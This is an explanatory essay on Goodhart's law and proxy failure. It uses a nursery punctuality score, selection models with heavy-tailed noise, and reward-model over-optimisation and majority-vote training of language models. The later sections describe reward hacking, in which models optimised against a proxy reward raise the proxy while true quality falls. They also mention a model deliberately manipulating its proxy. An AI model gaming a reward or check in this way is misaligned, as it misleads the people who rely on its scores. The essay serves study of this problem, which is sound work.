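# Goodhart's Law and Consistency as a Target: How Optimising a Measurable Proxy Can Degrade the Goal

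## Goodhart's law, and how consistency comes to stand in for a goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people stand to gain by raising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975, and writers now apply it to schools, hospitals, scientific publishing and machine learning. The law also applies to consistency, which is an especially attractive measure. Keeping a child's surroundings the same, giving every class the same lesson and getting the same answer twice are all forms of consistency, and all are fairly easy to check.

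Suppose a nursery's managers want the children to develop well. This goal, the outcome that matters, is slow and hard to measure because a two-year-old's language develops unevenly and some effects of good care may not appear for years. So the managers record the share of the day's activities that begin within five minutes of their scheduled time. This number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal because the two have been correlated. It is a reasonable choice, since a nursery where snack, sleep and outdoor play happen on time probably has enough competent staff.

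Suppose the managers then tie the room leaders' bonuses to the number, making the proxy a target. Optimisation pressure is how hard the managers push for a higher score, and it grows with the size of the bonus and the severity of the consequences of a low score. Managers who paid no bonuses could still apply pressure through selection, by keeping the leaders with the best scores and dismissing the rest. A training procedure applies it to a computer model by adjusting the model towards higher scores. In the nursery, a carer who would once have let a child keep building a tower past ten o'clock might now clear the bricks away when the tower is half built, which raises the score.

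### From a remark about money to a maxim

Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, said in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, the regularity was the fairly stable relation between the money supply and what policymakers cared about, economic activity and prices. When they targeted the money supply to influence activity and prices, the relation broke down. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart complains mildly of being better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

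The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, probably earlier, since versions of his statement go back to 1969. According to Campbell's law, the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more it attracts what he called "corruption pressures", and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. His example was achievement tests. He thought test scores may well be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but when the scores become the purpose of the teaching, they lose that value and also distort the teaching. For the nursery, this distortion is the more serious effect because it harms the children's day, while a misleading number deprives the managers of some information.

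The best-known wording came two decades later, from critics of audit and accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), an anthropologist lecturing at Cambridge on the auditing of British universities, reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gave the example of examinations, where the more a good result is expected, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

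Goodhart wrote about the collapse of a statistical regularity, which is a relation between two quantities. Strathern's version leaves out the relation and refers only to a measure, which is a single quantity. In the nursery, if the staff keep honest records, the punctuality score is still a good measure of punctuality, since the activities really do begin on time. But the managers can no longer infer from punctuality that the children are doing well.

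Davies illustrates the point with two targets that remain good measures. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and a campaign to eliminate smallpox can count infections. In both cases the target is what people want to change, so there is no separate proxy that could diverge from the goal. Davies concludes that people should target what they care about rather than an easier substitute, but grants that this guarantees nothing, because people can game a direct measure too. This seems right as a correction to the slogan, but it is of limited use as advice to the nursery, whose managers chose a proxy because they had no practical way to measure development directly.

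### How pressure separates a proxy from its goal

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, gathered cases from government, business, machine learning, animal signalling and the brain, and argued that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, lies behind them. In their terms, a regulator pursues a goal by giving agents feedback based on a proxy, which is some output or property of the agents. The nursery's managers are a regulator and its room leaders are agents. Neither role requires awareness, so peahens that choose mates by plumage also act as a regulator, and the peacocks are the agents.

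The rats of the title lived in colonial Hanoi, where French officials afraid of plague paid a reward in 1902 for every dead rat and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, for every tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails. Then rats without tails began to appear in the streets, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed. Some people also began farming rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

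John and colleagues give three reasons why a regulator can rarely do without proxies. It cannot observe most goals directly. It cannot foresee every circumstance in which proxy and goal might diverge. It also has to choose between options, which requires ranking them, and a coherent ranking tends to reduce to a single number. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds that a decision may be due before the outcome is known. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody has that information yet. Similarly, the nursery's managers must settle this year's bonuses long before anyone can see how the children turn out.

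On this account, pressure towards failure arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some causes of the proxy are partly independent of the goal. In the nursery, a carer who sets out the paints before the children arrive starts the session on time and is also free to talk to them, so both the score and the children benefit. Waiting while a toddler works out how to fasten a coat helps the toddler but not the score. Breaking off a story in mid-sentence, or writing down the scheduled time instead of the real one, helps only the score. The managers introduced the bonus to encourage actions like setting out the paints. But actions that serve only the proxy are often easier, as John and colleagues observe, and effort drifts towards them, sometimes at the expense of waiting for the toddler.

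Nobody has to intend this. Even if the room leaders never thought about the bonus and the managers simply kept the highest scorers each year, the staff would gradually fill with people whose habits suited the clock.

Individual cases of this mechanism have a long literature. Proponents of the general claim, that greater causal complexity makes divergence more likely, describe it as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. They also stress that pressure does not guarantee failure, and that failure is often partial. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake them. Others, such as school grades, have inflated but may still be informative. Selection acting on the regulator can also limit the divergence. For example, a firm goes bankrupt if its internal targets lead it to make useless products. Parents would similarly limit the divergence at the nursery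 if they noticed that their children were miserable and took them elsewhere.

Pursuing a proxy can do good on balance, as an example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. Suppose the value of a situation is the sum of its happiness and its beauty, resources for producing them are limited, and a planner can measure only happiness and so maximises that. The planner ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the situation started with three units of each, its total value would fall from 6 to about 4.25. If it started with two of each, its total value would rise slightly, from 4. A chaotic nursery might likewise benefit from a crude timetable score that would damage a good nursery.

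Neth distinguishes a proxy that covers part of the goal, like the planner's, from one that merely correlates with the goal. The timetable score could be either. If a predictable day is itself good for young children, punctuality is part of what the managers want. But if punctuality only tends to occur where there are enough capable staff, forcing it up will not produce those staff.

### An objection, and what the reply concedes

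The journal printed the article together with twenty commentaries. In one of them, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues object that proxies often fail without any feedback loop driving them away from the goal. Their clearest example is the profit of academic publishers. Profit is a standard proxy for a firm's performance, and these firms report margins of 20 to 40 per cent. But researchers supply them with manuscripts and reviews for free, and the firms also benefit from indirect subsidies and monopoly rents from intellectual property. High profit was therefore a misleading sign of performance from the start, whether or not the pursuit of profit made it more misleading.

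John and colleagues accept the point but distinguish two kinds of proxy failure. In closed proxy failure, the kind they had described, a proxy gets worse because agents or selection push its value up. In open proxy failure, a proxy serves the goal badly for reasons outside that process. They insist on the distinction because the two can call for opposite responses. Relying more heavily on the proxy tends to make a closed failure worse but may help in an open one.

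The distinction is useful but harder to apply than it sounds. The reply classes the use of weakly validated tests in psychology as open if the researchers' goal is to understand the mind, and as closed if their goal is to communicate valid findings in competition for journal space. Early education is another difficult case. Samuelsson, also a commentator on the article, notes that preschool programmes with strongly academic aims have not produced better academic results, and suggests that focused training may be too narrow a proxy for something as complex as learning. That may be so, but the same result would appear if such programmes had never suited small children, whatever the pressure on them. To find out whether the bonus weakened the link between punctuality and development, the nursery's managers would have to know how strong that link was both before and after the bonus was introduced.

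### Four things called consistency

A nursery can be consistent in several ways besides keeping to a timetable. It can keep the surroundings the same, with the same room, toys and level of noise each day. Its carers can behave predictably, responding to crying in much the same way each time, so that a child learns what to expect. It can give every group the same story in the same words. When its staff assess the children, it can check that repeated ratings of the same child agree, whether they come from two observers or from one observer on Monday and again on Thursday.

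Different kinds of consistency can vary independently. A carer can be wholly predictable in a room that changes every week. A carer who reads from a fixed script delivers the same session to every group, but may be less predictable to any one child because the script doesn't adapt to what that child has just done. The timetable score mostly measures how uniform the delivery is, so a manager who reads it as evidence that the carers are predictable has already substituted uniformity for predictability.

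All four are tempting proxies because one can measure them without knowing what the goal is. One only has to compare a thing with itself on another occasion, or with a copy of itself. An inspector with a clock and no knowledge of child development can therefore score the nursery's punctuality to the minute. To score development, the inspector would need a view of what good development is, and people disagree about that.

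Consistency also often accompanies success. Stable surroundings suggest that somebody is in charge. A carer who pays attention to a child tends to respond in recognisable ways, and a common lesson plan can protect children from the worst improvised teaching. If a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, people who know the answer will agree, while people who are guessing will tend to give different answers. But we can't safely infer from agreement that an answer is right, because people who share a mistake also agree.

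### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and other scientists who build measurements distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when it is repeated, and validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose the nursery weighs its children on a scale that always reads three kilograms too high. A child of 14 kilograms gets a reading of 17 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable but always wrong, and repeating the weighing cannot reveal the fault, because a hundred readings of 17 average to 17. Finding it takes an outside check, such as a second scale or an object of known weight. A scale that scatters might show 12, 15, 13 and 16 for the same child. Any single reading is a poor guide, but the four average to 14, which is correct. Anyone who weighs the child twice can also see that this scale is unreliable, so it is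 less misleading than the first in that respect.

Validity also depends on how a measurement is used. If the staff want to know how much a child has gained since spring, the scale that reads three kilograms too high will still give the right answer, because the error is the same on both dates and cancels out. If a doctor needs the child's weight to set a dose of medicine, the same scale could do harm. Professional guidelines in psychology define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use.

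A proper argument for a test's validity draws on several kinds of evidence, including a theory of the trait in question, but researchers often settle for the statistical properties of the scores, which are simpler to report. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, the commentators who raised the case of psychological tests, call this "proxy pruning". Their main example is a widely used 36-item test of people's ability to read others' mental states from their eyes. Researchers often compare total scores on it between populations, yet a meta-analysis found that half of the estimates of its internal consistency, the extent to which the items agree with one another, fell below the level that psychologists conventionally accept. Even high internal consistency would not have shown what the total score measured.

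A third scale has a needle jammed at 17 kilograms, so it shows 17 for a baby, a toddler or a sack of flour. Its readings agree perfectly but carry no information about weight. If reliability became the target and the manufacturer were paid only for agreement between readings, it would have no reason to free the needle.

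## What choosing the highest scores does to the goal

Luck alone can make a proxy misleading when managers select by it. Suppose a company runs several hundred nursery rooms and keeps the room leaders with the best punctuality scores. Some of these leaders run good rooms, but others just had a month without illness or a room next to the garden door. Such luck raises the score without helping the children's development, so the top rooms will probably be somewhat worse than managers would judge from their scores. It is less clear whether very strict selection could leave the company with worse rooms than mild selection would. That depends on how common large strokes of luck are and whether they fall mostly to good rooms or bad ones.

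### The score as goal plus discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. In what follows, G and ξ are distances above or below their averages, so a room with G = 0 is an ordinary room.

The discrepancies between score and goal that harm selection are the ones that vary from case to case. A constant discrepancy doesn't change the ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an automated reward that is always too high by a fixed amount, which still ranks a language model's answers by their true quality. Similarly, a nursery scale that reads three kilograms too high still identifies the heaviest child.

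Let a be the variance of G, which measures how widely the goal varies between rooms, and b the variance of ξ. Let c be the covariance of G and ξ, which is positive if large discrepancies tend to occur in good rooms and negative if they tend to occur in bad ones. Suppose that G and ξ are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two.

To predict G from M, look for a number k that makes the remainder G − kM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of G with M is a + c, and the variance of M is a + b + 2c. The covariance of the remainder with M is therefore (a + c) − k(a + b + 2c), which is zero when k = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. It follows that

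E[G | M = m] = m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where the left-hand side is the expected goal value among rooms that score m.

If the goal and the discrepancy vary equally and independently, then a = b = 1, c = 0 and k is one half. A room with a score of 3 has an expected goal value of 1.5 and an expected discrepancy of 1.5. The children there are probably doing much better than average, but only half as far above average as the score suggests.

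Despite this shortfall, the formula describes a straight line, which slopes upwards whenever the score and the goal are positively correlated. A higher score then always predicts a higher goal value, however extreme the score. The shortfall can also disappear. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, large discrepancies occur mostly in bad rooms, k is 1.25, and a room with a high score is on average better than its score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same coefficient for the average goal value of all cases above a high threshold. (The paper prints the model once as G = M + ξ, but its results use M = G + ξ.) It assumes that a is greater than b, which guarantees a positive correlation.

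The goal can rise and then fall as selection gets stricter only if at least one of the assumptions above changes. The discrepancy may have heavy tails, the relation between score and goal may curve, or people may behave differently because of the measure.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if its extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. The timetable score cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits how much luck can raise it, but a citation count has no upper limit. Suppose a funder uses citations as a proxy for being a good scientist. Half of the applicants are good, with G = 2, and half are poor, with G = 0. The funder considers only applicants who score above some bar. If the bar is 5, a good applicant needs a discrepancy above 3 and a poor applicant needs one above 5.

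The table gives the percentage of passing applicants who are good, for three kinds of discrepancy. The normal discrepancy has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential one exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The power-law one, which has a heavy tail, is never below 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x².

| Bar | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
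| 2 | 96 | 88 | 80 |
| 3 | 99 | 88 | 90 |
| 5 | over 99.9 | 88 | 74 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 88 | 61 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 88 | 51 |

To pass a bar of 5, a good applicant needs a discrepancy above 3 and a poor one needs a discrepancy above 5. With the normal distribution, a discrepancy above 5 is about 4,700 times rarer than one above 3, so the bar keeps out almost all the poor applicants. With the exponential, the two extra points make passing about 7.4 times less likely wherever the bar is, so raising it doesn't change the percentage of good applicants among those who pass. With the power law, a good applicant passes a bar of 5 with probability 1/9 and a poor one with probability 1/25. At a bar of 100, they need discrepancies above 98 and above 100, which are almost equally likely, so choosing by score is little better than drawing lots.

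*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this three-way split for any goal with an upper limit and any discrepancy independent of the goal. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value approaches its maximum if the discrepancy is normally distributed and levels off below it if the discrepancy has exponential tails. If the tails are heavy, the average returns to that of the unselected population. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already proved a similar result for goals without an upper limit, where the average goal value grows indefinitely if the discrepancy is sufficiently light-tailed.

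Selecting only the highest scores can be unsafe even when score and goal are highly correlated overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the discrepancies between score and goal follow a power law, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal in the whole population. For ρ = 0.9, that fraction is about 48 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This warning applies only to heavy-tailed discrepancies. If the goal's own tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, extreme scores mostly come from extreme merit, and selecting on them works very well.

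Normally distributed discrepancies can also cause a reversal if their spread depends on the goal. If badly run rooms have erratic punctuality scores and well-run rooms have steady ones, the most extreme scores will come from badly run rooms. Gui and colleagues simulated this with a goal running from about −1.7 to 1.7. In the worst case, strict selection pushed the average goal value 1.9 below its peak, which was worse than choosing at random. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked about 83 per cent of pairs correctly, because most pairs do not include the extreme scores that strict selection picks.

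### Benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify failures by the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases. They call the law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi look instead at where the average goal value ends up as the score threshold keeps rising, and add a benign form of the law.

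| Form (2025 definitions) | What happens as the bar rises | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The goal approaches its maximum and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent discrepancy |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the score falls to zero | Jointly normal goal and discrepancy, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent discrepancy |
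| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy that is largest where the goal is low |

The example with a = b = 1 and c = 0 shows how the benign form arises, although it lies on the edge of the assumption about variances. Across all rooms, the correlation between score and goal is 0.71. Among rooms that score above 3, it is only about 0.3, yet their average goal value is about 1.75, far above that of an ordinary room. These rooms have similar scores, and the remaining differences between them are mostly due to luck, so the managers would learn little by ranking them.

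The two sets of definitions can conflict. When the goal is bounded and the discrepancy is independent of it and follows a power law, raising the bar makes the goal rise at first, then fall back to its average without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as strong, because the correlation becomes negative as the goal falls. Under the 2025 definitions it is weak, because that average is not the goal's minimum. The earlier definition would be more useful for deciding when to stop raising the bar.

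All the heavy-tailed results so far assume independence, except for the strong case in the table. To construct that case, Majka and El-Mhamdi give the goal an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and make large discrepancies likely only where the goal is small. If the discrepancy exceeds x with probability 1/x² overall, the average goal value among cases that score above 100 is about 1/10,000. If the discrepancy has a lighter tail and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, that average falls to about 1/1,000,000. The lighter tail gives a worse result because, in this construction, a rarer discrepancy requires a goal value even closer to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this form of dependence by hand, so the example does not show that lighter tails are generally worse. It does show that judging the danger requires knowing which cases have the large discrepancies, as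 well as how heavy the tail is.

If the goal has no minimum, stricter selection can lower its average value without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which this happens because the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a thicker tail where the goal is worse, even though it averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. Checking the measure's average error and typical spread would not reveal the problem.

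The paper also simulates a more lifelike case of dependence, in which a recommendation algorithm changes its user's preferences. The measure underestimated how quickly the user would become addicted to the recommendations. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, it correlated at 0.8 with the user's estimated satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest measured score, about 61,100, had a true value of only 986, while the best version available had a true value of about 56,500. The paper does not offer this simple simulation as proof that such failures happen in practice. But it is a plausible example of how a large discrepancy could arise, since the algorithm changes the conditions under which the measure was accurate.

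### Four mechanisms at the nursery

The benign, weak and strong forms are defined by their outcomes, while *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants by their causes.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting for noise along with the goal. The leader whose children all happened to stay healthy in March will probably score lower in April. In the model M = G + ξ, the measure M is the goal G plus independent normal noise ξ. Only an exact measure avoids this effect.

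Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relation. Suppose the managers noticed that punctuality goes with good care by comparing rooms that were punctual between 60 and 85 per cent of the time. A room that is punctual 99 per cent of the time may be one where the carers never let a game run on. The relation may always have been slightly curved, with the managers seeing too narrow a range to notice, or such rooms may work in a different way. Manheim and Garrabrant call the first case model insufficiency and the second a change in regime.

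In causal Goodhart, the managers' own intervention breaks the relation between the score and the goal. If they install a bell that moves every room on at the scheduled minute, they raise the score directly without improving development. They could also act on something that links the two. Contented children may change activities readily, which keeps the room on time. If the managers hand out stickers for lining up quickly, discontented children will line up too, and the score will no longer reflect contentment. Hiring enough staff for every room should improve both punctuality and care. But once staffing no longer differs between rooms, the remaining differences in punctuality have less to do with the quality of care, so selecting further on the score achieves less.

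Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. A leader who wants promotion and knows that the managers choose by punctuality might ask for the calmest group of children. If the managers offer a bonus, leaders who had kept honest records might start falsifying them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India that resembles the Hanoi rat scheme.

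These variants overlap. Writing down false times breaks the relation in the same way whether a manager or a room leader does it, but Manheim and Garrabrant would call it causal in the first case and adversarial in the second. A leader who pushes a room to 99 per cent to get a bonus produces an extremal failure for adversarial reasons. Heavy-tailed noise is also hard to classify. It is added to the goal, as in the regressional variant, but it can make the goal fall, which normally distributed noise cannot do if it is independent of the goal. So managers who discover that their most punctual rooms are bad cannot tell from this alone which mechanism is responsible.

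### Over-optimisation of reward models

In language models, researchers can measure the whole curve, because they can apply as much selection as they like and score the results each time. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It scores new answers, and developers use the score as a proxy for what people would prefer. Most later work starts from the experiment Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

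Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters provided them instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

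They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself towards answers that the proxy scores highly. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from where they started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly. With d as the square root of this divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with two curves:

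best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gain and β determines how fast it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

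Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training proxies on more comparisons also gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from choosing the highest scores, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This result comes from only two model sizes.

Gao and colleagues interpreted the fall in the gold score using the straight-line formula for independent normal noise. If regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect models of that generation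 to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Later evidence on tails fits this reading but does not settle it. Kwa and colleagues examined how two openly available reward models scored thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely cause, though a light-tailed score does not strictly imply a light-tailed error. They also thought the errors were probably not independent of true quality, so the reassuring theorem about light tails may not apply.

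The same rise and fall in the gold score has since appeared under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model rewarded for satisfying written checklists. On medical questions unlike those in training, its gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern consistent across methods and model sizes.

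*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. The best of n independent normal draws exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations, and the KL divergence for best-of-n is roughly log n, which is why the early gain is proportional to d. But a proxy's information about the goal comes only from its training comparisons, so in the paper's theory the achievable gain grows with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

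They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm curve accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. On either curve, peak gain rises slowly as the number of comparisons grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

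Other work suggests that a fall is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under its assumptions, the curve of true quality with best-of-n can take four shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, or immediate decline. Gui and colleagues give a looser limit, in which the curve changes direction no more often than true quality does as an answer's proxy rank rises.

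They also tested tasks where a program could verify the answers, instead of using another model as the gold standard. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt, failures among the top-scoring answers were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, they found no statistically supported decline when the reward model saw both question and answer. For one reward model that saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by about six percentage points at n = 256. These results suggest that moderate selection with a decent proxy is often safe. But Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, and Gui and colleagues prove that a curve still rising at the largest n tested may fall later.

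The proxy that agrees most often with the gold standard on a fixed set of examples may not be the best one to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this with judges that compare two stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size tested. But when used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating (on the Elo scale used in chess) rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

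The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge was itself a model trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with those votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Nobody had established that it was still a good judge of the optimised writers' stories, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

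## Agreement without accuracy: language models rewarded for repeating themselves

A procedure that always gives the same output agrees with itself perfectly, whether or not the output is correct. The scale jammed at 17 kilograms was one example. Another would be a carer who rates every child "average" each week so that the ratings match last week's. Perfect agreement of this kind takes almost no effort because it requires no information about the children.

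Suppose a respondent gives one of three answers each time a question is asked, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that two separate replies match is the sum of the squares of the probabilities, which is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Accuracy is 0.5 if the first answer is right and 0.3 if the second is, but agreement is 0.38 whichever answer is right. Agreement reaches its maximum of 1 when the respondent always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

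When a language model is rewarded for agreement, at least one bad answer that scores well is obvious beforehand, whereas someone optimising against a learned reward model has to find such answers by experiment.

### Questionnaires that repeat themselves

Psychologists met a milder version of this problem in mental testing. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that random error in a test weakens, or attenuates, its correlation with other things, which gives test-makers a good reason to want high reliability. They can raise internal consistency by dropping the items that agree least with the others. But in 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described the attenuation paradox, in which making the items agree more can, beyond a certain point, make the test a worse measure of the trait.

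Suppose the nursery wants a short questionnaire on sociability, which it defines as a child's average on four habits: sharing toys, joining games, comforting other children and talking to visitors. A child's level on each habit is the sum of a general part, common to all four, and a part specific to that habit. A carer's answer to an item adds random error. Suppose all these parts are independent and have a variance of 1.

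If the questionnaire has one item for each habit, each answer has a variance of 3 and any two answers have a covariance of 1, so they correlate at 1/3. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k items with an average correlation of r, which gives 0.67 here. The total score correlates with sociability at 0.91.

If the nursery instead uses four rewordings of the item about toys, the answers correlate at 2/3 and alpha rises to 0.89, but the correlation with sociability falls to 0.75. A test-maker who looked only at alpha would choose the worse questionnaire. Adding more rewordings would help little, because they average out the carer's random errors but add no information about games, comforting or visitors. With a hundred rewordings, alpha would be above 0.99, but the correlation with sociability would still be only 0.79.

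This is less serious than a constant answer because a child's habits with toys do reveal something about sociability, but they cover too little of the trait.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Developers often train language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using a program that compares the model's final answer with the known correct one. Known answers are expensive to collect, and for some questions nobody has them. A majority-vote reward replaces the known answer with whichever answer the model gives most often.

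In the version used in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes 16 responses to a question. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. A response receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training then uses the first eight responses to adjust the model, making responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The adjusted model writes the responses at the next step, so each adjustment also influences which answer is most common next time.

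Suppose a model answers a question with A half of the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent of the time, and B is right. With enough samples, A wins the vote. A simple approximation to the training step is

p → p + 0.4p(r − mean reward)

where p is an answer's probability and r is its reward. At first the mean reward is 0.5, because half of the responses match the vote. A therefore rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and B falls to 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.24.

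| Step | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Agreement with the vote rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and then 0.70, while accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and then 0.18. If A had been the right answer, the same steps would have raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70. A reward for the true answer would have raised the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.38 and then 0.48, putting it ahead of A after two steps.

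Under this update, the most common answer to each question never changes. With enough training, the model would give in a single response the answer it would originally have chosen by vote. That could still be a large improvement, since on many sets of questions a model's most common answer is right more often than a single response. But the model would not become more accurate than its original votes.

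Once all the responses agree, every reward equals the mean and the update is zero. A model that has settled on a wrong answer therefore gets no further signal from its own votes to correct it.

### Gains, stalls and collapses

In 2025 Zuo and colleagues used a majority-vote reward in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a vote among 64 of the model's answers rose from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. After training, even the average single response was more accurate than the vote had been before training. The simple update above cannot produce this result, because it treats each question separately and so keeps accuracy below the ceiling.

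In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran TTRL on five models and, for comparison, trained each model on the true answers. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives the gain from voting as a share of the gain from true answers.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | True answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
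| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 33.2 | 51.6 | 78.7 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 | 32.2 | 44.8 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 97 |

All five models improved, some almost as much as when trained with true answers. But the researchers trained and tested on the same questions, so the models given true answers could have memorised some of those answers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the remaining gap reflects better reasoning.

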